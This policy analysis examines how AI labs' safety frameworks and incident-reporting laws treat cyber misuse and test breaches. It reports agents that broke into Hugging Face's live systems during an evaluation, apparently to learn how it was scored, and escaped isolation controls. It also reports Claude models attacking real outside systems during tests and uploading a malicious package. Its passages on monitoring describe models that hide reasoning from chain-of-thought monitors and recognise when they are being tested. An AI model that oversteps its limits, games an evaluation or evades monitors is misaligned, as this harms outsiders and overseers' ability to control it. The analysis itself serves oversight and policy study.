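A breach during a test has some of the advantages of both observed misuse and pre-deployment evaluations. The target and the harm are real, as in a misuse case. Because the developer ran the test, it can also usually examine what the model did and count the runs in which nothing went wrong. Readers of public misuse reports can rarely do either.

The Hugging Face breach is strong evidence of capability because OpenAI's models got into another company's live systems, which no cyber range can demonstrate. However, the result applies to the whole set-up. METR's *Brief independent investigation of agents' behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (2026) found that about 700 of the roughly 1,200 agents that had communicated with one another joined the attack. A single agent, or a group with its normal safeguards, might have failed. To compare the breach with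 the Critical threshold, an investigator would also have to establish how well protected the breached systems were.

The breach is also evidence of propensity, which is what a model tends to do without being asked. Most cyber tests can't measure this because the testers tell the model to attack. OpenAI's cyber thresholds don't mention propensity. A weaker model might attack without instructions more often than a highly capable one.

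OpenAI's agents had instructions to develop attacks, but not against Hugging Face. METR concluded that they seemed to attack it mainly to learn how the evaluation was scored. This suggests that they were pursuing a good result by unauthorized means rather than showing a general tendency to cause damage, although the distinction made little practical difference to Hugging Face.

Anthropic's incidents are harder to interpret. Between July 30 and September 9, 2026, the company disclosed four cases in which Claude models broke into real outside systems during cyber tests. Anthropic had told the models that they were in a simulation, so a model could have attacked a real system by mistake. In *An alignment assessment of recent cybersecurity incidents* (2026), Anthropic found no attempt at concealment but still judged the behavior misaligned, because the models had discounted evidence that their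 surroundings were real and pursued their tasks recklessly.

These cases are therefore weaker evidence that a model would knowingly attack an outsider, but good evidence that it might fail to check whether its target was one. They also show that harm doesn't always require exceptional skill. In one case, Claude Mythos 5 uploaded a malicious package to a public software repository. Doing this can be easy, but the package could affect anyone who installed it.

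The problem also affects outside evaluators. Britain's AI Security Institute reported a separate breach from its own test runs in July 2026. OpenAI said in August that it would recommend security controls to outside organizations running the riskier tests on its models, which seems necessary for evaluators to keep testing models this capable.

Like misuse reports, such breaches are of little use for deciding whether a model has met an outcome threshold based on uplift. But they show that the usual formula for expected harm is incomplete if it counts only attempts that people choose to make. OpenAI seems to have accepted this in September, when it listed both malicious use and the model's own unauthorized actions as routes to severe cyber harm from a Critical model.

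They also show that good elicitation, which involves removing refusals and providing generous tools and budgets, makes a breach more likely and probably more serious. A tester can compensate with stronger isolation, but that may make the test less like a real attack.

### A test based on the incident

OpenAI based a propensity test on the Hugging Face breach. It took the hardest tasks from the original evaluation and added decoy targets to see whether a model would attack the surrounding security infrastructure instead of doing its assigned work. Without production safeguards, GPT-5.6 Sol attacked the decoys in 56 percent of the tests, while Astra never did. Astra still solved some of the tasks legitimately, so it hadn't avoided the decoys simply by giving up on the tasks.

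This is a good use of an incident because it lets developers test a new model in roughly the conditions where earlier ones failed. The perfect result still calls for some caution. On September 9, OpenAI revised Astra's system card to explain how the decoy test related to the model's training and to the incident. It added that observing no failures does not establish that a model is reliable in other settings.

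One concern is evaluation awareness, a model's recognition that it is being tested. A model that behaves well only when it recognizes a test could pass it and still attack a real system. According to Mowshowitz, OpenAI found more signs of this awareness in GPT-6.2 Astra than in GPT-6 Astra, while the two did about equally well on most alignment tests. He thinks the similar scores mean OpenAI is losing ground, since the tests have become less trustworthy and the models more capable. That doesn't necessarily follow, because a model can recognize a test and still behave the same way outside it, but the scores alone can't establish whether these models do.

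*Illustration: a rare failure among many agents.* Suppose that each agent has a one-in-1,000 chance of attacking an unauthorized target, and that the agents act independently. The chance that at least one of 1,200 agents does so is

1 − 0.999^1200 ≈ 0.70

or about 70 percent. A developer would need almost 3,700 tests without a single failure to lower the upper end of a 95 percent confidence interval to one in 1,000. A hundred perfect results would lower it only to 3.6 percent.

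The agents in the Hugging Face incident communicated with each other, so their actions weren't independent. If one agent can persuade others to join an attack, how far the attack spreads matters more than the chance that it starts, and tests of a single agent can't measure that spread.

Monitoring is meant to catch the failures that such tests miss, but it also has weaknesses. Part of OpenAI's system reads the model's chain of thought, the reasoning it writes out before acting. OpenAI found that GPT-6.2 Astra was less likely than Sol to include incriminating information in that reasoning. When testers told Astra to evade the monitors, it sometimes succeeded, and in some tests it was better at this than Sol. Mowshowitz expects that reading the chain of thought will soon have little value in the cases that matter most. He accepts that monitors can still catch some attempts when they have access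 to a model's actions as well as its reasoning. OpenAI's main reply is that it found these weaknesses largely by telling the model to evade monitoring, and that Astra violated security restrictions less often than Sol overall.

### Anthropic and Google

Anthropic's clearest responses to misuse were operational. It began building a detector after the extortion case of August 2025. After GTG-1002, it improved its classifiers for cyber misuse and started work on systems to detect autonomous attacks earlier. Both responses targeted behavior Anthropic had just seen, and neither required it to decide whether any model had crossed a threshold.

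Anthropic's formal policy moved in the other direction, dropping the cyber category in February 2026, about three months after the company disclosed GTG-1002. Anthropic's (2026) public notes describe version 3.0 of the policy as a comprehensive rewrite that introduced safety roadmaps and regular Risk Reports on its released models. The notes on version 3.0 and the next three versions don't mention cyber. Anthropic was still adjusting thresholds in other areas, since version 3.3 revised the one for chemical and biological weapons to fit the threat better.

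Anthropic had no cyber threshold, but it held Mythos Preview back from general release in April because tests showed the model's cyber abilities. Version 3.1 of its policy, which took effect the same month, clarified that Anthropic may pause development or take other measures even when the policy doesn't require it. Anthropic can therefore restrict a dangerous model quickly, but outsiders have no written standard for judging whether it should have done so sooner or when it may relax the restrictions.

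The Risk Reports could have provided some of that explanation, but the August 2026 report has no cyber chapter. Version 3.2 allows the trust that helps oversee Anthropic to request an outside review of these reports. Such a review is a useful check on the risks a report covers, but reviewers may have little to assess on subjects it omits.

Anthropic's two kinds of response also apply to different models. Its strongest cyber safeguards are on the Fable and Mythos models, which did best in tests, but the attackers in its September 2026 report used less capable Anthropic models. A developer that bases its safeguards only on test scores could therefore leave attackers with a model good enough for ordinary intrusions.

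Google has made fewer visible changes. The lower tier in its April 2026 framework, called tracked capability levels, doesn't cover cyber. A lower tier for cyber would have fit the 2025 evidence fairly well, since the known campaigns caused real damage but nothing close to a catastrophe.

Misuse has influenced Google's safeguards less directly. Google DeepMind used the threat intelligence group's records to choose which attacks to test, so incidents could affect a rating by changing the tests behind it. This keeps the final decision based on one model's abilities, but it is slow because an attack has to happen, enter the records and become a test before it can affect a new model's rating.

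### Why the responses differed

Tests usually led to safeguards for one model, such as limits on access, stronger refusals and protection of its weights. This makes sense because a test assesses a particular model before its wide release. An incident shows where a control failed, and the same control often covers many models. After the Hugging Face breach, for example, OpenAI extended monitoring to all models at least as capable as Sol, whether or not they were rated Critical.

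Observed misuse had the least effect on formal ratings. One reason is that developers rate models before release, while attackers mostly use models that are already available. A provider can also ban an attacker and improve its classifiers without reconsidering the model's rating. This solves the immediate problem but can leave broader questions about thresholds unresolved. For example, the GTG-1002 campaign showed that a model could do most of the labor in an intrusion, which was relevant to every developer's definition of High as well as to Anthropic's classifiers.

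The breach may have had a greater effect because OpenAI's own models had harmed another company, from OpenAI's computers, during work that OpenAI controlled. It could not blame an outsider or ban an account, and continuing the same work risked another breach. Pausing was expensive, but OpenAI could do it immediately and on its own.

The division between tests and incidents has exceptions. The August test results also led OpenAI to pause some work with Astra, and the law led to a new governance document without either kind of evidence. The pattern also depends on the reasons companies give. A developer may prefer to cite tests because they make a decision look planned, or may leave out an incident that influenced it. OpenAI's account of its two-week pause is fairly credible because citing the breach meant admitting that its controls had failed.

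## Whether incident data should trigger safety commitments

Misuse has had little effect on formal risk ratings partly because developers never promised that it would. OpenAI, Google and Anthropic can all consider real-world evidence under their safety frameworks, but none of the three has committed to strengthening safeguards after a confirmed cyberattack that used one of its models. Such a commitment would make developers respond to evidence that their tests had missed. It could also make them less willing to look for that evidence or publish it.

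### What the frameworks say about real-world evidence

Early safety frameworks tied safeguards to capability. According to *Anthropic’s RSP v3.0*, by GovAI, an AI policy research organization, Anthropic's first policy promised a pause if the company couldn't put adequate safeguards in place before a model reached the next capability level. Later policies kept this structure. METR compared twelve policies and lists nine elements they tend to share, which include testing schedules and conditions for halting development but not responding to incidents.

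Google comes closest to giving incidents a defined role. When a model has reached a threshold and Google is deciding whether the remaining risk is acceptable, it may consider "the historical incidence and severity of related events". The more often attackers appear to try to misuse such models, the stronger the safeguards would need to be. Google may also revise its assessment after release in response to new incidents.

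This clause applies only to models that have already reached a threshold. Google treats the risk from any other model as acceptable, so a record of attacks couldn't trigger these safeguards by itself. The record could still affect whether Google decides that a model has reached the threshold, because Google may look at monitoring data when it assesses capability.

Under the Preparedness Framework, OpenAI decides whether a model has crossed a threshold by "holistic judgment based on the totality of available evidence". That evidence could include a real intrusion, although OpenAI's only example is the quality of the tests. If OpenAI finds "reasonable evidence that our safeguards are not working as expected", it promises to check the information and review the safeguards. Its Safety Advisory Group can also speed up a decision when the company's understanding of a model suddenly changes. OpenAI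 therefore has to review its safeguards after some incidents, but doesn't have to strengthen them or test the model again.

OpenAI's *Frontier Governance Framework*, which it wrote to meet legal requirements, is more explicit. It lists investigations of serious incidents as a source for risk assessments. For models subject to the EU's AI Act, it also gives a serious incident as an example of what might require OpenAI to update the report justifying a model's risk.

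Anthropic promises that its Risk Reports will cover test results and, "as appropriate", other evidence. It publishes these reports every three to six months. It must do an extra analysis between reports for certain new models, but not in response to an attack. Anthropic has no cyber threshold that such evidence could help show a model had crossed.

All three companies already accept real-world outcomes as triggers in another area, the automation of AI research. A model reaches one of Google's levels if it "has been used to accelerate AI development" well beyond historical rates. Anthropic's threshold can depend on an observed doubling in the rate of AI progress. For its Critical level, OpenAI distinguishes a "leading indicator" (what a model can do) from a "lagging indicator" (a fivefold speed-up that lasts for several months).

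A cyber threshold could also have a lagging indicator, such as a confirmed attack of a certain kind. The main difference is that attackers try to hide their progress, which makes it harder to measure than a developer's own research progress.

### The case for a trigger

A confirmed incident shows what a model can do against a real target when combined with an attacker's software and staff. OpenAI accepts that outsiders may get more from a model than its testers did, and it promises to reassess its tests as elicitation methods improve. The software an attacker builds around a model is one of those methods. If a model does something in a real intrusion that it failed to do in tests, the developer has direct evidence that the tests were too weak.

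The Frontier Model Forum supports a limited version of this argument. It recommends that developers draw on incident reports in their threat models (accounts of how attackers might use AI), because attackers keep finding uses that nobody anticipated. It doesn't propose that an incident should automatically change a model's safeguards.

OpenAI's experience with the Hugging Face breach supports the same conclusion. Constantin reports that OpenAI's chief scientist, Jakub Pachocki, said afterwards, "For AI, you should expect the unexpected." A company that expects some of its predictions to fail has good reason to decide in advance how it will respond to those failures.

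Incidents can also be harder to dismiss than test scores. A developer can attribute a high score to contamination or to the lack of defenders on a cyber range, but neither explanation applies to a break-in at a real company. This argument is stronger for the Hugging Face breach, which had a named victim and an outside investigation, than for GTG-1002, where critics disputed how much the AI had done and only Anthropic had the records to settle the dispute.

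The best reason for a written rule is that it limits the developer's discretion. Developers can already respond to incidents voluntarily, and they often do. But the executives who decide whether to restrict a model after an attack also answer for the revenue the company would lose by restricting it. If the company adopted a rule beforehand, outsiders can compare the decision with that rule.

### Objections and replies

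The most obvious objection is that incidents arrive too late, as OpenAI implies when it argues for preparing against unprecedented harms. This is a decisive reason not to replace tests with incident data, but a weaker reason not to use both, because small incidents can set off a trigger before large ones occur. GTG-1002 fell far short of severe harm, yet it showed how attackers might automate much larger campaigns. An incident trigger would not help, however, if the first serious attack had no smaller predecessor.

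Incident data also depend on who is looking for incidents, as Guru and colleagues at Anthropic accept. A developer with no threat intelligence team might never confirm an incident, and so would face fewer obligations. Regulators could reduce this problem by requiring a minimum level of monitoring and by letting victims and security firms report cases. OpenAI already says it may learn of an incident from sources including users, regulators and the press. These measures would work less well for open-weight models, since nobody can monitor a copy on an attacker's own computer.

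A related worry is that triggers penalize developers that disclose incidents, which discourages disclosure. No developer makes this argument in its framework. Fried and Sabin reported that OpenAI disclosed six safety incidents in September 2026, and two months later California sued the company over the Hugging Face breach. The suit concerns the breach, not the disclosures, but another company's lawyers could still conclude that it is safer not to disclose incidents.

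The usual remedy is to leave people worse off for hiding an incident than for reporting it. In American aviation, pilots who promptly report an unintentional violation to a confidential system can generally avoid a penalty for it, though accidents and crimes are excluded. AI developers who report misuse quickly could get similar protection. The first consequence of a report should also be mild, such as a new test, so that developers lose little by filing one.

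Another objection is that an incident may reflect a rival's model as much as the developer's own. Anthropic uses similar reasoning to explain why it stopped promising to meet its strictest standards regardless of what other companies do. It argues that if careful developers pause while others continue, the developers with the weakest protections set the pace. This is a serious argument against requiring one company to withdraw a model after an attack that several models could have supported. It is much weaker against retesting, which costs little and could apply to every developer with a comparable model.

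Finally, a single attack can be unrepresentative. It may have succeeded because the operators were unusually skilled or the victim was badly defended. The Frontier Model Forum thinks a single evaluation is unlikely to settle whether a model has crossed a cyber threshold, and recommends relying on several sources of evidence. The same caution should apply to attacks, though an unusual one should still be enough to make a developer reassess the model's rating.

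### How marginal-risk provisions treat rivals' models

Google's framework considers both the history of related events and marginal risk, which is the risk that a model adds when comparable models are already available. An attack that uses a rival's model can affect these two considerations in opposite ways. It suggests that attackers want such models, which would call for stronger safeguards. It also suggests that they already have a dangerous alternative, so Google may conclude that its own model adds little risk. Google doesn't explain how to weigh these considerations against each other.

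OpenAI sets stricter conditions for relaxing its safeguards. It must first rigorously confirm that another developer has released a model at the High or Critical level without comparable protection. It must also find that relaxing its own safeguards would not meaningfully increase the overall risk of severe harm. A misuse report could help establish the first condition but not the second.

Anthropic's chief executive and the officer responsible for the policy normally approve a Risk Report. If marginal risk plays a major role in the decision to go ahead, the company's board and the trust that helps oversee it must also approve the report. When Anthropic relies on marginal risk and judges the industry's overall risk to be high, it must explain how its models compare with competitors' and what it has done to encourage regulation.

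Suppose attackers using three companies' similar models cause $600 million in added harm a year. If any one company withdrew its model, most of its attackers would switch to one of the others, and the total would fall only to $580 million. Each company's marginal contribution is therefore $20 million, and the three contributions add up to $60 million, a tenth of the total. If every company considers only its own marginal contribution, nobody is responsible for the other $540 million.

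Anthropic could have made this argument about GTG-1002, since the group relied on open-source tools and might have connected another company's model to its software. Nobody knows how well that would have worked, though retesting the available models would have been one way to find out.

### Four ways to design a trigger

An incident could require a new evaluation, count as evidence in a threshold decision, or lead directly to safeguards. Alternatively, a developer could act only when the rate of incidents passes a limit. The table gives an example of each rule and the details a developer or regulator would have to settle.

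| | New evaluation | Evidence in a threshold decision | Direct safeguards | Incident rate |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Severity | One successful intrusion | Any case relevant to the threshold | Several victims, or serious damage to one | A fixed minimum for each case |
| Confirmation | Provider's records or a victim's evidence | Better evidence gets more weight | Provider's records and outside evidence | The same standard in every period |
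| Attribution | The model did a substantial part of the work | An estimate of the model's share | Strong evidence that this model did the work | A rule for attacks that used several models |
| Deadline | 30 days | 60 days, or before the next major release | 72 hours | End of each quarter |
| Who decides | Threat intelligence staff start the process | Safety advisory group, with written reasons | The rule itself, with an outside reviewer for appeals | An auditor checks the count |
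| How it ends | The developer publishes the results | New evidence changes the decision | A retest shows that the limits are unnecessary or that permanent ones work | Two quarters below the limit |

The first rule would clearly have required a new evaluation after GTG-1002. A 30-day deadline, counted from the end of Anthropic's ten-day investigation, would have fallen in late October 2025, before the company disclosed the incident publicly. Testers could have run Claude on a closed cyber range, once with an ordinary scaffold and once with software comparable to the attackers', a comparison still missing from the public record.

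The result would not have obliged Anthropic to do anything more, because the company had no cyber threshold. The rule also would not have applied to OpenAI, which had rated GPT-5 below High a few weeks earlier, unless it covered similar models from other companies. Covering those models would require developers to share incident reports with each other early and confidentially.

The second rule is closest to what OpenAI's "totality of available evidence" already allows. It would add one requirement, a written explanation of how the advisory group weighed each serious incident. This would be useful in cases like GTG-1002, where reasonable people could disagree about the rating. The cyber tiers that OpenAI later wrote for its governance framework give "coordinated campaigns affecting multiple organizations" as an example of the lowest tier. The middle tier includes models that can automate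 and scale up existing attacks. It resembles High, except that its definition refers to uplift for "small organizations".

The campaign fits the first description and much of the second. It is unclear whether a state-sponsored group counts as a small organization, or how much uplift the group got. A written explanation would let outsiders see how the developer had answered these questions, though it wouldn't settle them.

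There are precedents for direct safeguards, although tests rather than incidents prompted them. When OpenAI couldn't rule out Critical capabilities in Astra, it introduced stricter controls while testing continued. Under version 2.2 of its policy, Anthropic was to upgrade a model's safeguards while running a follow-up assessment to confirm that the model didn't need even stronger ones. After an incident, a developer could similarly impose temporary limits first and decide on permanent ones later.

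For GTG-1002, such limits might have meant identity checks in late September for customers running automated security tools against many outside networks. These checks would also have inconvenienced legitimate security testers. Anthropic's response, which included banning accounts and improving its classifiers, partly served the same purpose. A rule would mainly have added a deadline and a standard for judging the response.

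*Illustration: when a temporary limit is worth its cost.* Suppose the limits cost customers and the developer $3 million a week and last four weeks, or $12 million in total. If the incident reflects a dangerous new capability, they prevent $100 million in harm. If it doesn't, they prevent nothing. The limits are worth imposing if the chance of a dangerous capability is greater than

$12 million ÷ $100 million = 12%

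A developer could reasonably act at 20 percent and still decline to say that the model had crossed a threshold, so it makes sense to separate temporary safeguards from formal ratings. Acting at 20 percent is harder to justify if the safeguards are hard to lift, so the rule needs to set an end date for them or a test that can end them.

The rate of incidents is the least reliable trigger, because it is so sensitive to detection and chance.

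Suppose a developer sets a limit of eight detected serious incidents per quarter. If 20 serious incidents happen in an average quarter and the developer detects 25 percent of them, it counts five on average. If incidents occur independently, it will count eight or more in about 13 percent of quarters and has a 44 percent chance of doing so at least once in a year. If the developer improves its monitoring and detects half of the incidents, the chance of reaching the limit in any quarter rises to 78 percent, even though attackers' behavior has not changed.

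Developers could correct for undetected misuse by having testers pose as attackers and measuring what share of them the monitoring catches. If it catches half, ten detected incidents suggest about 20 in total. The correction would be too small if real attackers are better at hiding than the testers, which seems likely.

Whether GTG-1002 would exceed a limit of eight depends on what is counted. The campaign would stay under the limit if it counted as one incident, and probably also if it counted as a handful of successful intrusions, but it would far exceed the limit if each of the roughly 30 targets counted. A rate is still useful as an early warning, but a developer shouldn't have to restrict a model because of a number that is so easy to change by choosing a different unit.

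The most workable rule is probably to require a retest and a written decision by fixed dates after a confirmed incident. Automatic safeguards could be limited to cases where the developer has strong evidence and the harm may be continuing. The frameworks would need few changes to accommodate this, except Anthropic's, which would first need a cyber threshold.

### What the law requires

Incident-reporting laws require developers to report certain events to the authorities but mostly let them choose their own safeguards. California's Senate Bill 53 has applied since January 2026, and New York's RAISE Act, which follows it closely, takes effect in January 2027. In the EU, the AI Act sets the basic duty to report, and the code of practice for general-purpose AI sets deadlines for companies that signed it.

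| Law | What developers must report | Deadline |
|---|---|---|
| California, SB 53 | "Critical safety incidents", including harm from a catastrophic risk, deaths or injuries from loss of control, and some deception of the developer by a model | 15 days after discovery; 24 hours if there is an imminent danger of death or serious injury |
| New York, RAISE Act | Largely the same kinds of incident | 72 hours after determining that one has occurred |
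| EU AI Act and code of practice | "Serious incidents", including deaths, serious harm to health or property, and serious disruption of critical infrastructure | From 2 to 15 days under the code, depending on the harm; 5 days for serious cybersecurity breaches |

California's definition of catastrophic risk would leave out nearly all the misuse that AI companies have reported. A cyberattack counts only if a single incident could cause more than 50 deaths or serious injuries, or more than $1 billion in damage, and the model acted with "no meaningful human oversight, intervention, or supervision". GTG-1002 came before the law took effect, but it would have met neither condition, because its known damage was far too small and people approved the main steps.

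The automated attacks that Google reported in November 2026 might meet the condition about human oversight, but the law would require a report only if they also caused, or at least threatened, damage on a scale that nobody has reported. It therefore requires little reporting of smaller attacks, which might provide the early warning of catastrophic cyberattacks that the law is meant to give.

European law is broader, covering serious harm to property and breaches of laws that protect fundamental rights, which could include some large thefts of personal data. Whether GTG-1002 qualified would depend on who the victims were and what they lost, which Anthropic hasn't published. If it qualified as a serious cybersecurity breach, a signatory following the code would have had to submit a first report within five days of learning that its model was involved. Anthropic's initial investigation took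 twice that long, so the report would have had to be provisional. The code allows for this by requiring further reports as the investigation continues.

None of these laws requires a developer to strengthen its safeguards just because it has filed a report. In the EU, if a serious incident undermines the developer's justification for a model's risk, the developer must reassess the risk, update its report, and add safeguards if it finds the risk unacceptable. The Next Web (2026), in *The EU can now inspect AI models, block market access, and fine providers 3%*, reports that since August 2 the European Commission has been able to evaluate general-purpose models and restrict their sale. It can also impose fines of up to 3 percent of global turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher.

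California's SB 53 works more indirectly, by requiring large developers to comply with the safety frameworks they publish. The state can seek up to $1 million for a violation. If a developer's framework promised to retest a model within 30 days of a confirmed attack, breaking that promise could be illegal. The legal risk makes a voluntary trigger more credible but also gives developers a reason to keep their promises vague.

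Under the EU's code, a developer could use an incident rate alongside a capability threshold but not instead of one. As METR quotes the code, signatories must define risk tiers "in terms of model capabilities" and may then add risk estimates or "other suitable metrics".

### Breaches during research and testing

The laws are least clear about harm that a model causes while its developer is testing it. California's definition of catastrophic risk covers risks from both developing and releasing a model. But a model's deception of its developer counts as a reportable incident only if it occurs "outside of the context of an evaluation designed to elicit this behavior" and shows a materially greater risk of catastrophe.

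The Hugging Face breach is a difficult case under this wording. According to OpenAI, its models "circumvented controls intended to isolate them" during a cybersecurity evaluation. The evaluation was designed to elicit hacking, not an escape, so the exception may not apply. But getting around a technical control isn't necessarily deception. If it wasn't deception here, the breach may not have been reportable in California, since nobody died or was injured and the damage was apparently far below $1 billion.

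California sued OpenAI over the breach on November 16, arguing that inadequate safeguards made the attack foreseeable (Los Angeles Times, 2026, *California sues OpenAI, alleges it endangered the public by building AI without safeguards*). The case could establish what precautions developers must take to protect outsiders during a test, whether or not the breach met the definition of a reportable incident.

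OpenAI could cite Pachocki's admission that it underestimated the model to argue that it didn't foresee the breach, while the state could cite the same admission to argue that a careful developer would have allowed for the possibility. OpenAI's governance framework, published two months before the breach, may also matter. Its listed security measures include that "model execution is sandboxed, with restricted egress by default", meaning that models run in isolation with limited access to outside networks. If a court treated that as a binding description of OpenAI's practice, developers would have to be much more careful about what they write in such documents.

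OpenAI has since given incidents a larger place in its own plans, though this doesn't show what the law required in July. Its early guidelines for training safety cases have three parts: investigating misalignment incidents, technical safeguards, and operational practices. Its November account of how it manages risk also has a section on responding to incidents and disclosing them, listed alongside the safeguards for each stage of a model's life.

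The European Commission may soon address the same problem. On December 4, Reuters (2026) relayed a Bloomberg report that the Commission plans to open formal investigations of Anthropic and OpenAI over their test breaches as early as that month. The Commission had reportedly asked both companies by mid-October how they test and contain their models (The Next Web, *EU investigates OpenAI and Anthropic over agent hacks, Euronews reports*, 2026).

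Some lawyers quoted in that coverage argue that the Commission has no authority over such tests because the AI Act exempts research. The Act excludes research, testing and development done before a model goes on the market, but it doesn't exclude testing in real-world conditions. The companies never intended to test their models on real victims, so it is uncertain whether their tests count as real-world testing. The exemption is also a weaker defense for any model that was already on the market when it was tested. If the lawyers are right, European reporting rules will not cover many of the incidents that have most changed developers' safeguards.
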